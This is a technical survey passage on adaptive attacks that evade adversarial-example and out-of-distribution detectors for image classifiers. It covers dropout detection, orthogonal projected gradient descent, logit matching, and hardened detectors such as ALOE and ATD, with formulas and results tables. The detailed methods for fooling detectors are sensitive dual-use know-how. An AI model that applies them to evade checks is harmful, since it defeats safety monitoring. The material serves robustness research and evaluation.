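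Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed detecting adversarial examples by applying PCA to the image. On MNIST, adversarial digits put far more weight on the last components than ordinary digits do. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the image. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger blank grid, so the border pixels of ordinary digits are almost always exactly zero, and the last 74 components consist mostly of those pixels. A standard attack changes border pixels slightly because it has no constraint against doing so. An attacker who leaves them unchanged removes the difference. The difference is also not a general property of attacks, since it depends on a blank border, which CIFAR-10 photographs lack.

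The three detectors that are themselves neural networks did worst under attack, while the dropout detector was harder to defeat. The neural network detectors' outputs are smooth functions of the image, so the gradient methods that find errors in one network also work on the classifier and detector joined together.

### The dropout detector

This detector scores an image by how much the softmax outputs $p^{(r)}$ vary across $L$ dropout passes:

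$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \big\|p^{(r)}\big\|_2^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} p^{(r)}\Big\|_2^2$$

$U$ is the variance of each class's probability across passes, summed over the classes. For two passes with outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), it is 0.36. Carlini and Wagner used 30 passes and flagged any image with $U$ above 0.02. The idea is that an ordinary image keeps its label whichever units are off, while an altered image's wrong label depends on a fragile combination of units.

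The detector caught 96% of MNIST images altered by FGSM and JSMA, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It caught 75% of images altered by Carlini and Wagner's fixed attack on MNIST and, to their surprise, 95% on CIFAR-10.

Their first adaptive attack followed the recipe that had worked before. They built a combined classifier whose extra class had the value

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (1 + U(x) - \tau)\cdot \max_j Z_j(x)$$

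$G$ assigns an image to the extra class exactly when $U$ exceeds the threshold, so any image that $G$ assigns to the target label is a successful attack. The formula correctly describes the attacker's goal, but the attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images.

The reason was the scale problem described above. $U$ is computed from softmax probabilities, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole attack, and gradient descent rarely finds a solution even though solutions exist.

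For the second attempt they left $U$ out of the loss. If the network gives the target label whichever units are off, the outputs will agree and $U$ will be small without further effort. They therefore sampled $K$ versions of the network, each with its own fixed set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z^{(j)}}(x')$$

Every term in this attack uses logits, so the scale problem disappears. The attack evaded the detector 98% of the time. The average distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which made the changes almost visible to people. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still imperceptible.

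Carlini and Wagner consider this dropout-based detector the only one of the ten methods that they did not completely break. The attack must work on unseen dropout patterns, which makes it about as hard as fooling a network whose parameters the attacker does not know. On CIFAR-10, the attack still evaded the detector with changes that a person looking at the images would not have noticed.

A report based only on the first attempt could have accurately stated that the detector withstands a white-box adaptive attack 60% of the time. Both attempts used the same network, detector and attacker knowledge, and differed only in the loss. A detection rate measured under one attack is therefore an upper limit on the rate under the best attack, and a failed attack may show only that the evaluator chose the loss badly.

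### Perturbation waste

Later evaluations mostly used a weighted sum. Write $\mathcal{L}(x')$ for the classifier's loss on the target label, which is low when the network outputs $t$. The attacker stays within the budget and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x') + \lambda\, s(x')$$

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, identify a systematic weakness of this approach, which they call perturbation waste. An attack wastes part of its perturbation budget when it pushes one condition well past the point where it is met while the other is still unmet. For example, it may push an image's score $s$ far below the detector's threshold while the network still labels the image correctly. This can happen because lowering $s$ further always lowers the weighted sum.

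A better value of $\lambda$ can reduce the waste, but the attacker does not know it beforehand, and it may differ from image to image. It may even change during one attack, since the image is ordinary only at the start, and in the worst case no constant value works throughout.

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one condition at a time. Each step follows only the classifier's gradient until the network outputs $t$, then only the detector's. If a detector step changes the label from $t$, the attack switches back to the classifier's gradient. It never takes a step to satisfy a condition that already holds, and there is no $\lambda$ to tune.

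Switching has a problem of its own. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step for one condition undoes progress on the other. The second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, removes from each step the part that affects the other condition. Let $a = \nabla\mathcal{L}$ be the classifier's gradient and $b = \nabla s$ the detector's. While the label is still wrong for the attacker, the step goes against

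$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b$$

which is the classifier's gradient minus its component along the detector's gradient. Once the network outputs $t$, the roles of $a$ and $b$ swap.

Suppose the image has only two pixels, with $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = (-2, 1)$. A plain descent step subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of $a$ from the image. To first order, it changes the classifier's loss by $-\eta\,(a \cdot a) = -10\eta$ and the detector's score by $-\eta\,(a \cdot b) = +5\eta$. The network moves towards the target label, and the image becomes more suspicious. For the orthogonal step, $a \cdot b = -5$ and $b \cdot b = 5$, so

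$$a_\perp = (3,1) + (-2,1) = (1, 2)$$

Subtracting $\eta\,(1,2)$ changes the classifier's loss by $-5\eta$ and the detector's score by $-\eta\,(-2 + 2) = 0$. The attack makes slower progress on the label but doesn't change the detector's score. This is true only to first order, because both gradients change as the image moves, so the steps have to be small.

The projection in the published formula is ambiguous. Read literally, the formula projects the detector's gradient onto the classifier's, which here gives 1.5 × (3, 1), a longer step in the same direction as the plain one. But the surrounding text makes clear that the result should be orthogonal to the detector's gradient.

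The orthogonal step equals the weighted sum $a + \lambda b$ with $\lambda = -(a\cdot b)/(b \cdot b)$. In the example, $\lambda = 1$, which gives the direction $(1,2)$. The method in effect calculates a new weight at every step, whereas the older approach uses one fixed weight for the whole attack.

### Four more detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four detectors that nobody had broken. Each relies on a different supposed sign of tampering.

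- **Honeypot.** The designers train the network to react strongly to a few small patches of pixels. An attack that follows the gradient tends to recreate the effect of these patches, and the detector looks for the resulting activations.
- **Dense Layer Analysis.** A second network reads the activations of the first and classifies them as ordinary or adversarial.
- **Sensitivity Inconsistency.** A second classifier sees a transformed version of the image. The detector flags the image if the two classifiers' outputs differ too much.
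- **Steganalysis.** The detector computes statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding hidden messages in images.

The first three detectors protect CIFAR-10 networks, and the last protects an ImageNet network. The table shows how often a targeted attack both fooled the network and passed the detector, with L-infinity budgets of 0.01 and 0.031 (about 8/255). Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the orthogonal method and the second is for the selective one. The second column gives the highest success rate consistent with the designers' own evaluations.

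| Detector | Designers' tests | Budget 0.01, 5% false alarms | Budget 0.031, 5% false alarms | Budget 0.031, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100%, 99.8% | 100%, 99.6% | 92%, 63% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 13% | 37%, 83% | 100%, 100% | 72%, 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | 9% | 93%, 91% | 100%, 100% | 98%, 89% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% (orthogonal only) | 100% (orthogonal only) | 62% (orthogonal only) |

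In the last column, the attacks succeed most of the time even though the detector discards half of all ordinary images, a rate that would make most systems useless. The paper's text gives a success rate above 99.9% for the honeypot detector at that setting, but the rates in the table are no higher than 93%.

Neither method is always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis with the smaller budget, the selective method succeeded more than twice as often as the projection method, possibly because when the two gradients point in similar directions, the projection removes part of the step that would have helped with both conditions.

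The published steganalysis detector counts how often pairs of pixel differences occur. Counting has no useful gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues built a smooth approximation of the counts. They also replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network. Their result therefore shows that an attacker can manipulate these statistics, but it is weaker evidence about the detector as published. For the other three detectors, they used the designers' code and trained models. The teams behind the honeypot detector and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the images evaded their detectors.

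### Imitating an ordinary image

The attacks described so far lower the detector's score directly or almost directly. Another approach makes the network's internal representation of the altered image resemble that of an ordinary image of the target class. Any score computed from that representation should then also be ordinary.

The best-documented case is the "odds" test, a detector presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2019. It adds random noise $n$ to an image and checks whether some class $i$ gains on the predicted class $y$. The statistic has two parts:

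$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_n\big[Z_i(x+n) - Z_y(x+n)\big]}_{\text{fragility under noise}} + \underbrace{Z_y(x) - Z_i(x)}_{\text{confidence without noise}}$$

The detector flags the image if the sum is too high for any class. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used this decomposition to explain why the test does well against fixed attacks. PGD leaves the network overconfident in the wrong class, so the second part of the sum becomes abnormally large. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just across the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label back, so the first part becomes large. The network is less confident on ordinary images than on PGD images, and noise is less likely to change their labels than those of minimally changed images. An attacker can aim for an adversarial image with the same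 moderate confidence and stability under noise.

Tramèr and colleagues did this by picking an ordinary image $x_t$ of the target class and minimising

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

They attacked the designers' CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, at which the designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. The attack always fooled the network. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one type of noise and 10% when it combined ten types. When they also averaged the loss over random noise, the detection rate fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector flags ordinary images.

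Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found nearly the same attack. Instead of copying one image, they average the logits of many ordinary images in the target class, once without noise and once with it, and make the altered image match both averages. They also tested the countermeasure that the designers of the odds test had considered, which is to run a standard attack while averaging its loss over noisy copies of the image. These are the detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10:

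| Noise level used by the detector | Fixed attack | Standard attack averaged over noise | Logit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The middle attack takes the detector into account, but the detector still catches about half or more of the images. The dropout case showed the same pattern with a different detector. The attack averages over noise, which addresses fragility but not abnormal confidence, and the detector tests for both. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that averaging over a detector's randomness is not enough if the loss is wrong.

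Matching also worked against a much more complicated defence. It generates an image and a label from hidden variables, combines four terms into a score for each class, and rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to lower the detector's score directly, but this was slow and failed. The defence's CIFAR-10 version starts by extracting features with an ordinary pretrained network, so they altered the image until its features matched those of an image from another class. This fooled the classifier and the detector every time.

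On MNIST, attacks by Tramèr and colleagues on this defence succeeded about 90% of the time, a rate that turned out to reflect the defence's unreliability. The classifier draws random samples for each prediction and gets even unaltered digits wrong in 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random samples, which did not affect accuracy, the success rate rose to 100%.

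Matching depends on how easily an attacker can change the network's internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to work poorly on networks that have undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images with their correct labels), because their representations are much harder to change.

### Detectors whose designers had tried adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, including the odds test and the generative classifier. Five of the thirteen include a detection step. Nearly all of the thirteen papers already reported adaptive attacks, which hardly any did in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the claimed robustness of every defence, using only techniques already in the literature. They sent their results to the designers of each defence, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed them.

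One of the detectors, built for speech recognition, transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result agrees with the beginning of the full transcription. Its designers had tried to evade it with a loss covering both transcriptions, but the attack often failed even with no limit on how much the audio could change. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of an error in the attack, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole recording.

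Their own version of the attack used nearly the same loss, but pushed the transcription of the first part of the audio towards the beginning of the target phrase. Pushing it towards the current full transcription would have made the two terms of the loss conflict, because that transcription is still wrong while the attack is running. The attack succeeded every time, and the median size of the largest change to the sound wave rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

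Another detector combines two opposite tests. An image must keep its class probabilities when the detector adds noise, and a gradient attack must also be able to change its label within a few steps. An image near a decision boundary should fail the first test, and an image far from one should fail the second. Its designers tested the detector with an attack that minimised a sum of four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could minimise all four at once, so they used a simpler attack. They made an image that the model misclassified with very high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero with no detections, and accuracy on ImageNet to below 1%.

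They also found that the designers' implementation of PGD left out the sign operation that normally fixes the size of each step. This weakened the attacks in the evaluation and affected the detector, which counts PGD steps as a measure of distance to the boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude from these cases that nobody can automate the evaluation of a defence. They argue that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. Standard automated attacks also do not apply directly to systems with a detector. Bryniarski and colleagues likewise advise against applying their own method blindly.

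The same caution applies to USAD, the test that judges images in batches, because its 82% detection rate is against an adaptive attack that its own designers created. That rate is an upper limit, and the cases above give no reason to assume it is close to the true rate.

### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

A defender can run the adaptive attack, add the resulting images to the detector's training data, and repeat. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with a detector that uses the logits of an image with and without added noise. After training on images from the logit-matching attack, the detector caught 62.7% of new images from that attack at a 5% false-alarm rate. When they attacked again with a loss that included the retrained detector, the detection rate fell to 1.7%.

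Next they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time making 1,000 new images that evaded the current detector and training it on them. The final detector caught 83.1% of logit-matching images but only 2.9% of images made specifically against it. Both adaptive rates are lower than the false-alarm rate, so the detector was less likely to flag an adaptive attack than an ordinary photograph. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. An experiment with one network on CIFAR-10 can't establish such a general claim, but it shows that many rounds of retraining may achieve almost nothing.

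The last of the five detectors that Tramèr and colleagues studied is a more successful example. It uses a separate detector for each class, trained to reject attacked images from all the other classes. In one version, an ordinary network picks the label, and that label's detector accepts or rejects the image. In the other, the detectors' scores determine the label. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and at first expected the defence to hold.

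Tramèr and colleagues found a flaw in the designers' attack. It raised the highest score among the detectors for all wrong classes, but only the detector for the label that the network outputs affects the decision. The attack could therefore use its perturbation budget on a detector that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, ran the attack for every class, and kept the best result. With a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second.

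The attack only partly breaks the defence, since the second version still protects more than a third of the images. Doubling the number of steps and restarting from ten random points lowered the accuracy by only one more percentage point, and Tramèr and colleagues thought further large reductions were unlikely. However, adversarial training of the classifier alone protects more of them, so the detectors offer no advantage over the simpler defence.

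Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) make much stronger claims in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train only the detector, a standard image network with two outputs, on images from the orthogonal attack. This avoids the loss of accuracy on ordinary images that adversarially training a classifier usually causes. They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

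Before this training, the detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 against fixed PGD on all three datasets, but their average AUROC against the orthogonal and selective attacks was between 0.00 and 0.13. After training, that average was 0.98 or 0.99, and no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. The successful attacks are strong evidence that a detector can be perfect against fixed attacks and still rank nearly every adaptive example as more normal than an ordinary image. The evidence that training makes the detectors robust is weaker, because it comes from attacks that failed, and there are several reasons to doubt that better ones would fail too.

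Lapid and colleagues tested the detectors on two attacks, the one used to train them and a closely related one. Hosseini and colleagues' first detector caught 62.7% of images from the kind of attack used to train it, but only 1.7% of images from a new attack.

Their results for different budgets also look odd, because the attacks became less successful as the budget grew, with success rates of up to 17% at some of the smaller budgets. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get worse as the budget increases. The attacks at the larger budgets must have missed solutions that existed. Lapid and colleagues observed that the attacker's loss stopped falling after a few steps and stayed high. They interpret this as a sign of robustness, but a badly behaved gradient would produce the same pattern.

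Hosseini and colleagues' detector, one of the earlier failures, received only the logits, ten numbers without noise and ten with it. These detectors receive the whole image, which gives them far more information, so the training may have made them considerably harder to evade. Measuring how much harder would require attacking them with a loss designed for the trained detectors, targeting each wrong class in turn, and checking that the success rate does not fall as the budget grows.

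## Attacks designed to defeat out-of-distribution detectors

Many attacks on adversarial-example detectors failed because the same change had to fool both the network and the detector. An attacker who starts from an OOD image only has to fool the detector, because any label the network gives that image is wrong.

With higher scores more suspect, as before, the two basic attacks are

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} s(x+\delta)\ \text{ for an OOD input } x, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} s(x+\delta)\ \text{ for an in-distribution input } x$$

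An attacker can lower a detector's out-of-distribution score so that it misses an unfamiliar input, or raise the score so that it flags a familiar one. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that slows down when fog makes its camera images unfamiliar. If an attacker lowers the score of the foggy images, the car does not slow down.

Many papers also report an AUROC with ordinary and OOD inputs attacked at once, which is a much harder test. Suppose an ordinary image scores 0.1, an OOD image scores 0.4, and an attack can move any score by 0.2. Attacking either image alone leaves the OOD image with the higher score. Attacking both gives 0.3 for the ordinary image and 0.2 for the OOD one, so the order reverses. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that this effectively doubles the perturbation budget, and they consider attacks on one set at a time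 more realistic. A deployed detector has a fixed threshold, so attacks on OOD inputs affect only its miss rate, and attacks on ordinary inputs affect only its false-alarm rate.

### Starting from an unfamiliar image

The bus in photograph B had the logits 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and a softmax score of 0.528, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 flagged it. If the attacker raises only the cat logit, from 1 to 2, the score falls to 0.29 and the detector accepts the bus as a cat. Photograph A is a real cat with the logits 4, 1 and 0. To get it accepted as a dog at the same threshold, the attacker has to raise the dog logit from 1 to about 4.9, a change nearly four times as large, because the logit for the correct label is already high.

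*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks of this kind on eleven networks. Unaltered OOD images are of limited use to an attacker, who cannot choose their labels and has to accept low confidence. In one CIFAR-10 example, the average top probability was 0.53, which a detector can easily catch. Sehwag and colleagues therefore picked a target label at random and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network confident in it.

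They tried this against two detectors for CIFAR-10 networks. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and nudges each image towards higher confidence before scoring it. The other, a confidence-calibrated classifier, learns during training to give equal probabilities to synthetic images near the edge of the training data. On unaltered images, ODIN caught more than 78% from every OOD source, and the calibrated classifier caught 83.5% of ImageNet photographs and 88.3% of those from VOC12, a set of everyday scenes. These are the miss rates after the attack, at a 5% false-alarm rate:

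| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

The attack's loss used only the network's output, not the detector's score. The attack still fooled both detectors because it made the network confident in a wrong label, and both detectors treat high confidence as a sign that an image is in-distribution.

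The low numbers in the table are poor evidence of robustness. ODIN caught nearly all the images that started as noise, but on a different network the same attack got close to 100% of them past ODIN. The calibrated classifier's miss rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size. Without that limit, an attacker can replace the whole image with an ordinary photograph, which the detector would usually accept, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients were uninformative. The true miss rate is therefore at least 47.5%, and probably higher.

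They also attacked classifiers that adversarial training had hardened against altered in-distribution images. For a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, this training cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 22.9%. When the attack started from other images, the hardened network did worse in every case except MNIST digits:

| Starting images | Attack reaches the random target label |
|---|---|
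| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 22.9% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% |
| Random noise | 87.9% |

The gap was even larger for an adversarially trained MNIST network. Attacks that started from digits succeeded 1.5% of the time, while those from every other source succeeded at least 95% of the time. Adversarial training stabilizes the output around the training images but does not constrain it elsewhere.

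Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network that started from random noise succeeded only 7.1% of the time when the target was the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Attackers may still struggle to get a particular label from a hardened network, but they can choose whichever label is closest if they only need the system to accept the image.

As a first defence, Sehwag and colleagues added a "background" class to the network and trained it on both attacked OOD images and attacked ordinary ones. When they used 5,000 ImageNet photographs as the OOD images, the success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. They report that training on one OOD source can also help against others. Most later defences build on this idea of training on attacked OOD images.

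### ALOE and its claimed gains

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) considered attacks that make OOD images look in-distribution and attacks that make in-distribution images look OOD. In their example of harm from the second kind, an attacker alters a stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car does not stop. To attack a softmax-based detector, they lower the entropy of the output on OOD images and push the output towards equal probabilities on in-distribution images. For the Mahalanobis detector, they attack the final detection score directly.

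Their defence, ALOE, extends a technique called outlier exposure, in which the network learns to give equal probabilities to a large collection of unrelated images. ALOE attacks both the ordinary images and the outliers during training and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[-\ln p_y(x+\delta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln p_i(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

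where $x$ is a training image with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training. The right-hand term looks for the change that makes the network most confident about an outlier, then trains the network to be unsure about the result.

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets. The attack takes ten steps with a budget of 1/255 and alters both the in-distribution and the OOD images.

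| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | Miss rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.916 | 0.103 | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.885 | 0.325 | 90% |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 0.986 | 0.343 | 99% |
| Adversarial training on ordinary images only | 0.872 | 0.667 | 98% |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 | 54% |
| ALOE with ODIN | 0.986 | 0.927 | 42% |

The main claim is that ALOE with ODIN improves AUROC by 58.4 points over the best detector without adversarial training. The classifier lost almost no accuracy on ordinary images, at 93.9% compared with 94.1%.

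But the last column shows that even against this very small budget, the best version missed 42% of attacked OOD images when the threshold was set to pass 95% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-100 it missed 88%. Detection got worse with larger budgets. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, ALOE with ODIN had an AUROC of 0.788 and a miss rate of 78%.

Chen and colleagues count a slightly altered in-distribution image as in-distribution, because a small change does not alter what the image depicts. A robust OOD detector should therefore accept it. When they used PGD to fool the classifier alone, ALOE with ODIN flagged only 8.7% of the resulting images, which is correct behaviour by their definition. But this means that even a perfectly robust OOD detector could pass an altered stop sign to a classifier that misclassifies it, so a safety analysis should not credit such a detector with catching this kind of failure.

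### Stronger attacks on hardened detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ALOE and other defences at 8/255 with an end-to-end attack, which follows the gradient of the final detection score back to the pixels. Their OOD images came from eight datasets, including digits, birds, flowers and indoor scenes. These are AUROC values for CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Unaltered | Ordinary images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
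|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| OSAD | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE with maximum softmax probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT with OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD (their own defence) | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ATOM trains on attacked outliers and unattacked ordinary images. OSAD trains only on ordinary images and adds components that remove noise and reconstruct the clean image. HAT is a form of adversarial training for classifiers. OpenMax replaces the softmax with a layer that allows for unknown classes.

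Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier methods do worse than chance. This is true when the attack alters both the in-distribution and the OOD images, where the best earlier detector has an AUROC of 0.415. When only the OOD images are attacked, several hardened detectors stay slightly above 0.5. The transformer has the best AUROC on unaltered data but ranks every attacked pair in the wrong order, so anyone choosing a detector by its results on unaltered images would have picked one of the least robust in the table.

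Three flaws in earlier tests explain much of the difference between the claims and these results:

- **Small budgets.** The main ALOE results allow changes of 1/255, an eighth of the budget here.
- **Attacks on the wrong output.** OSAD's designers attacked the classifier and then measured the detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues did the same, OSAD's detection AUROC barely changed, at 0.813. When they attacked the detector itself, it fell to 0.544.
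- **Attacks on one side only.** ATOM's designers considered only altered OOD images, so nothing in its training protects it against false alarms. Its AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.156 when the attacker alters the ordinary images.

These flaws do not fully explain why published results differ. With both in-distribution and OOD images attacked at 4/255, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.755 for ALOE on CIFAR-10, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 0.373. The two tests used different networks and OOD sets, and probably different training outliers. The choice of OOD set alone has a large effect. With OOD images attacked at 8/255, ALOE's AUROC was 0.757 on a set of indoor scenes and 0.434 on COIL-100, a set of photographed objects. An engineer using a published robustness figure therefore has to check the OOD data as well as the attack budget.

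### The adversarially trained discriminator

Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose ATD, a defence that has three parts and does not use the classifier's confidence. A pretrained HAT classifier with its last layer removed turns each image into features. A generator produces artificial features meant to resemble those of ordinary images. A discriminator learns to separate the features of ordinary images from both the generated features and those of real outliers (photographs of food).

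During training, PGD is used to attack the ordinary images and the real outliers, but not the generated features. The generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, so its output is already adversarial, and attacking it as well lowered the AUROC. The robust features matter most. When they were replaced with features from a classifier trained without adversarial examples, the AUROC with both sets attacked fell from 0.693 to 0.029.

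The evaluation of ATD is more thorough than most. It uses 100 PGD steps, compared with ten for the other defences, and the AUROC stopped changing after 50 steps. When both sets were attacked, AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, lowered the AUROC only from 0.693 to 0.688. ATD's designers ran these attacks themselves, so the figures are still upper limits on its true performance.

ATD's results also depend on the size and difficulty of the task. The last row uses half the budget of the second and third, and so compares directly only with the first:

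| In-distribution data | Budget | Unaltered | Ordinary images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.943 | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.877 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.553 |
| TinyImageNet | 4/255 | 0.883 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.635 |

An AUROC of 0.862 sounds high, but it allows many misses. If the scores of ordinary and OOD images both followed normal distributions with the same spread, the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate would be

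$$\Phi\big(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For ATD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gives 28% on unaltered images and 54% when the attacker alters the OOD ones. Real scores can be worse than this formula suggests. It gives 39% for ALOE's attacked AUROC of 0.913, while Chen and colleagues measured 54%.

### Choosing the training outliers

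*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) found that ALOE and ATD both depend heavily on the outliers used in training. Both were notably worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, particularly under attack, when trained with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise as outliers instead of TinyImageNet.

They explain this with a simple model. Ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution centred at zero, the OOD inputs that the system will meet are centred at distance $d$, and the training outliers are centred at distance $d'$ in the same direction, all with a standard deviation of one. The best robust classifier puts its boundary halfway to the training outliers, at $d'/2$. An attacker who can move any input by $\epsilon$ then causes these error rates:

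$$\text{false alarms} = 1-\Phi\Big(\frac{d'}{2}-\epsilon\Big), \qquad \text{misses} = 1-\Phi\Big(d-\frac{d'}{2}-\epsilon\Big)$$

With $d = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, moving the training outliers further away has the following effect:

| Distance of training outliers | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | less than 0.1% | 69.1% |

Distant training outliers are easy to separate from ordinary inputs, so the classifier learns a boundary too far from the ordinary data. If the training outliers all lie on one side of that data and the real OOD inputs lie on the other, the classifier accepts all the OOD inputs. Training outliers that surround the ordinary data would solve this problem, at least in the model. Mirzaei and colleagues conclude that training outliers should be diverse and close to the ordinary data, but still show something different from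 it.

Their method, RODEO, generates such outliers by first looking up words close in meaning to each class label, for example "nail" for "screw", and adding descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then starts from a real training image and changes it to match the new description. A filter discards results that still look like the original class. RODEO then adversarially trains a classifier on the real images and the generated outliers, and uses the probability the classifier gives to the outlier class as the OOD score.

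Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead changed the training loss. ALOE trains only on attacked images, which tends to lower performance on unaltered ones. HALO's loss has separate terms for performance on unaltered inputs and for how much the output changes under attack, so an engineer can adjust the balance between them. It also borrows a helper term from HAT. This term applies a change twice the usual size to an image and trains the network to give the result the same label that an ordinary network gives the image after the usual change. The network then learns to be stable within the budget but not far beyond it, where stability would reduce accuracy.

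Averaged over the OpenOOD datasets, HALO's AUROC exceeds the next best method's by 3.15 points on unaltered data, 8.99 when the attack alters ordinary images, 6.79 when it alters OOD images and 5.44 when it alters both. Mirzaei and colleagues tested RODEO against PGD with 1,000 steps and two versions of AutoAttack, and report gains of up to 50 points under attack. These results don't show which method is more robust, because HALO's figures are averages and RODEO's is the largest gain across several tasks. Because they are all gains over other methods, they also don't give the remaining miss rate, which a safety analyst needs at their own threshold and on OOD data like their own.

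### Scoring many noisy copies

All of these defences require retraining the network. Stoica and colleagues propose ROSS, which can be added to an already trained network. It uses an existing score $b(x)$ that is higher for more familiar inputs, the reverse of the convention used so far. ROSS makes 25 copies of the image, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each, and scores them all. It then computes the median $S$ of the 25 scores and their median absolute deviation $M$, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. The idea is that the scores of ordinary images should change less under noise than those of OOD images.

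The final score is

$$\min(S_{95}, S) + \max(0,\, S - S_{95})\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\Big)$$

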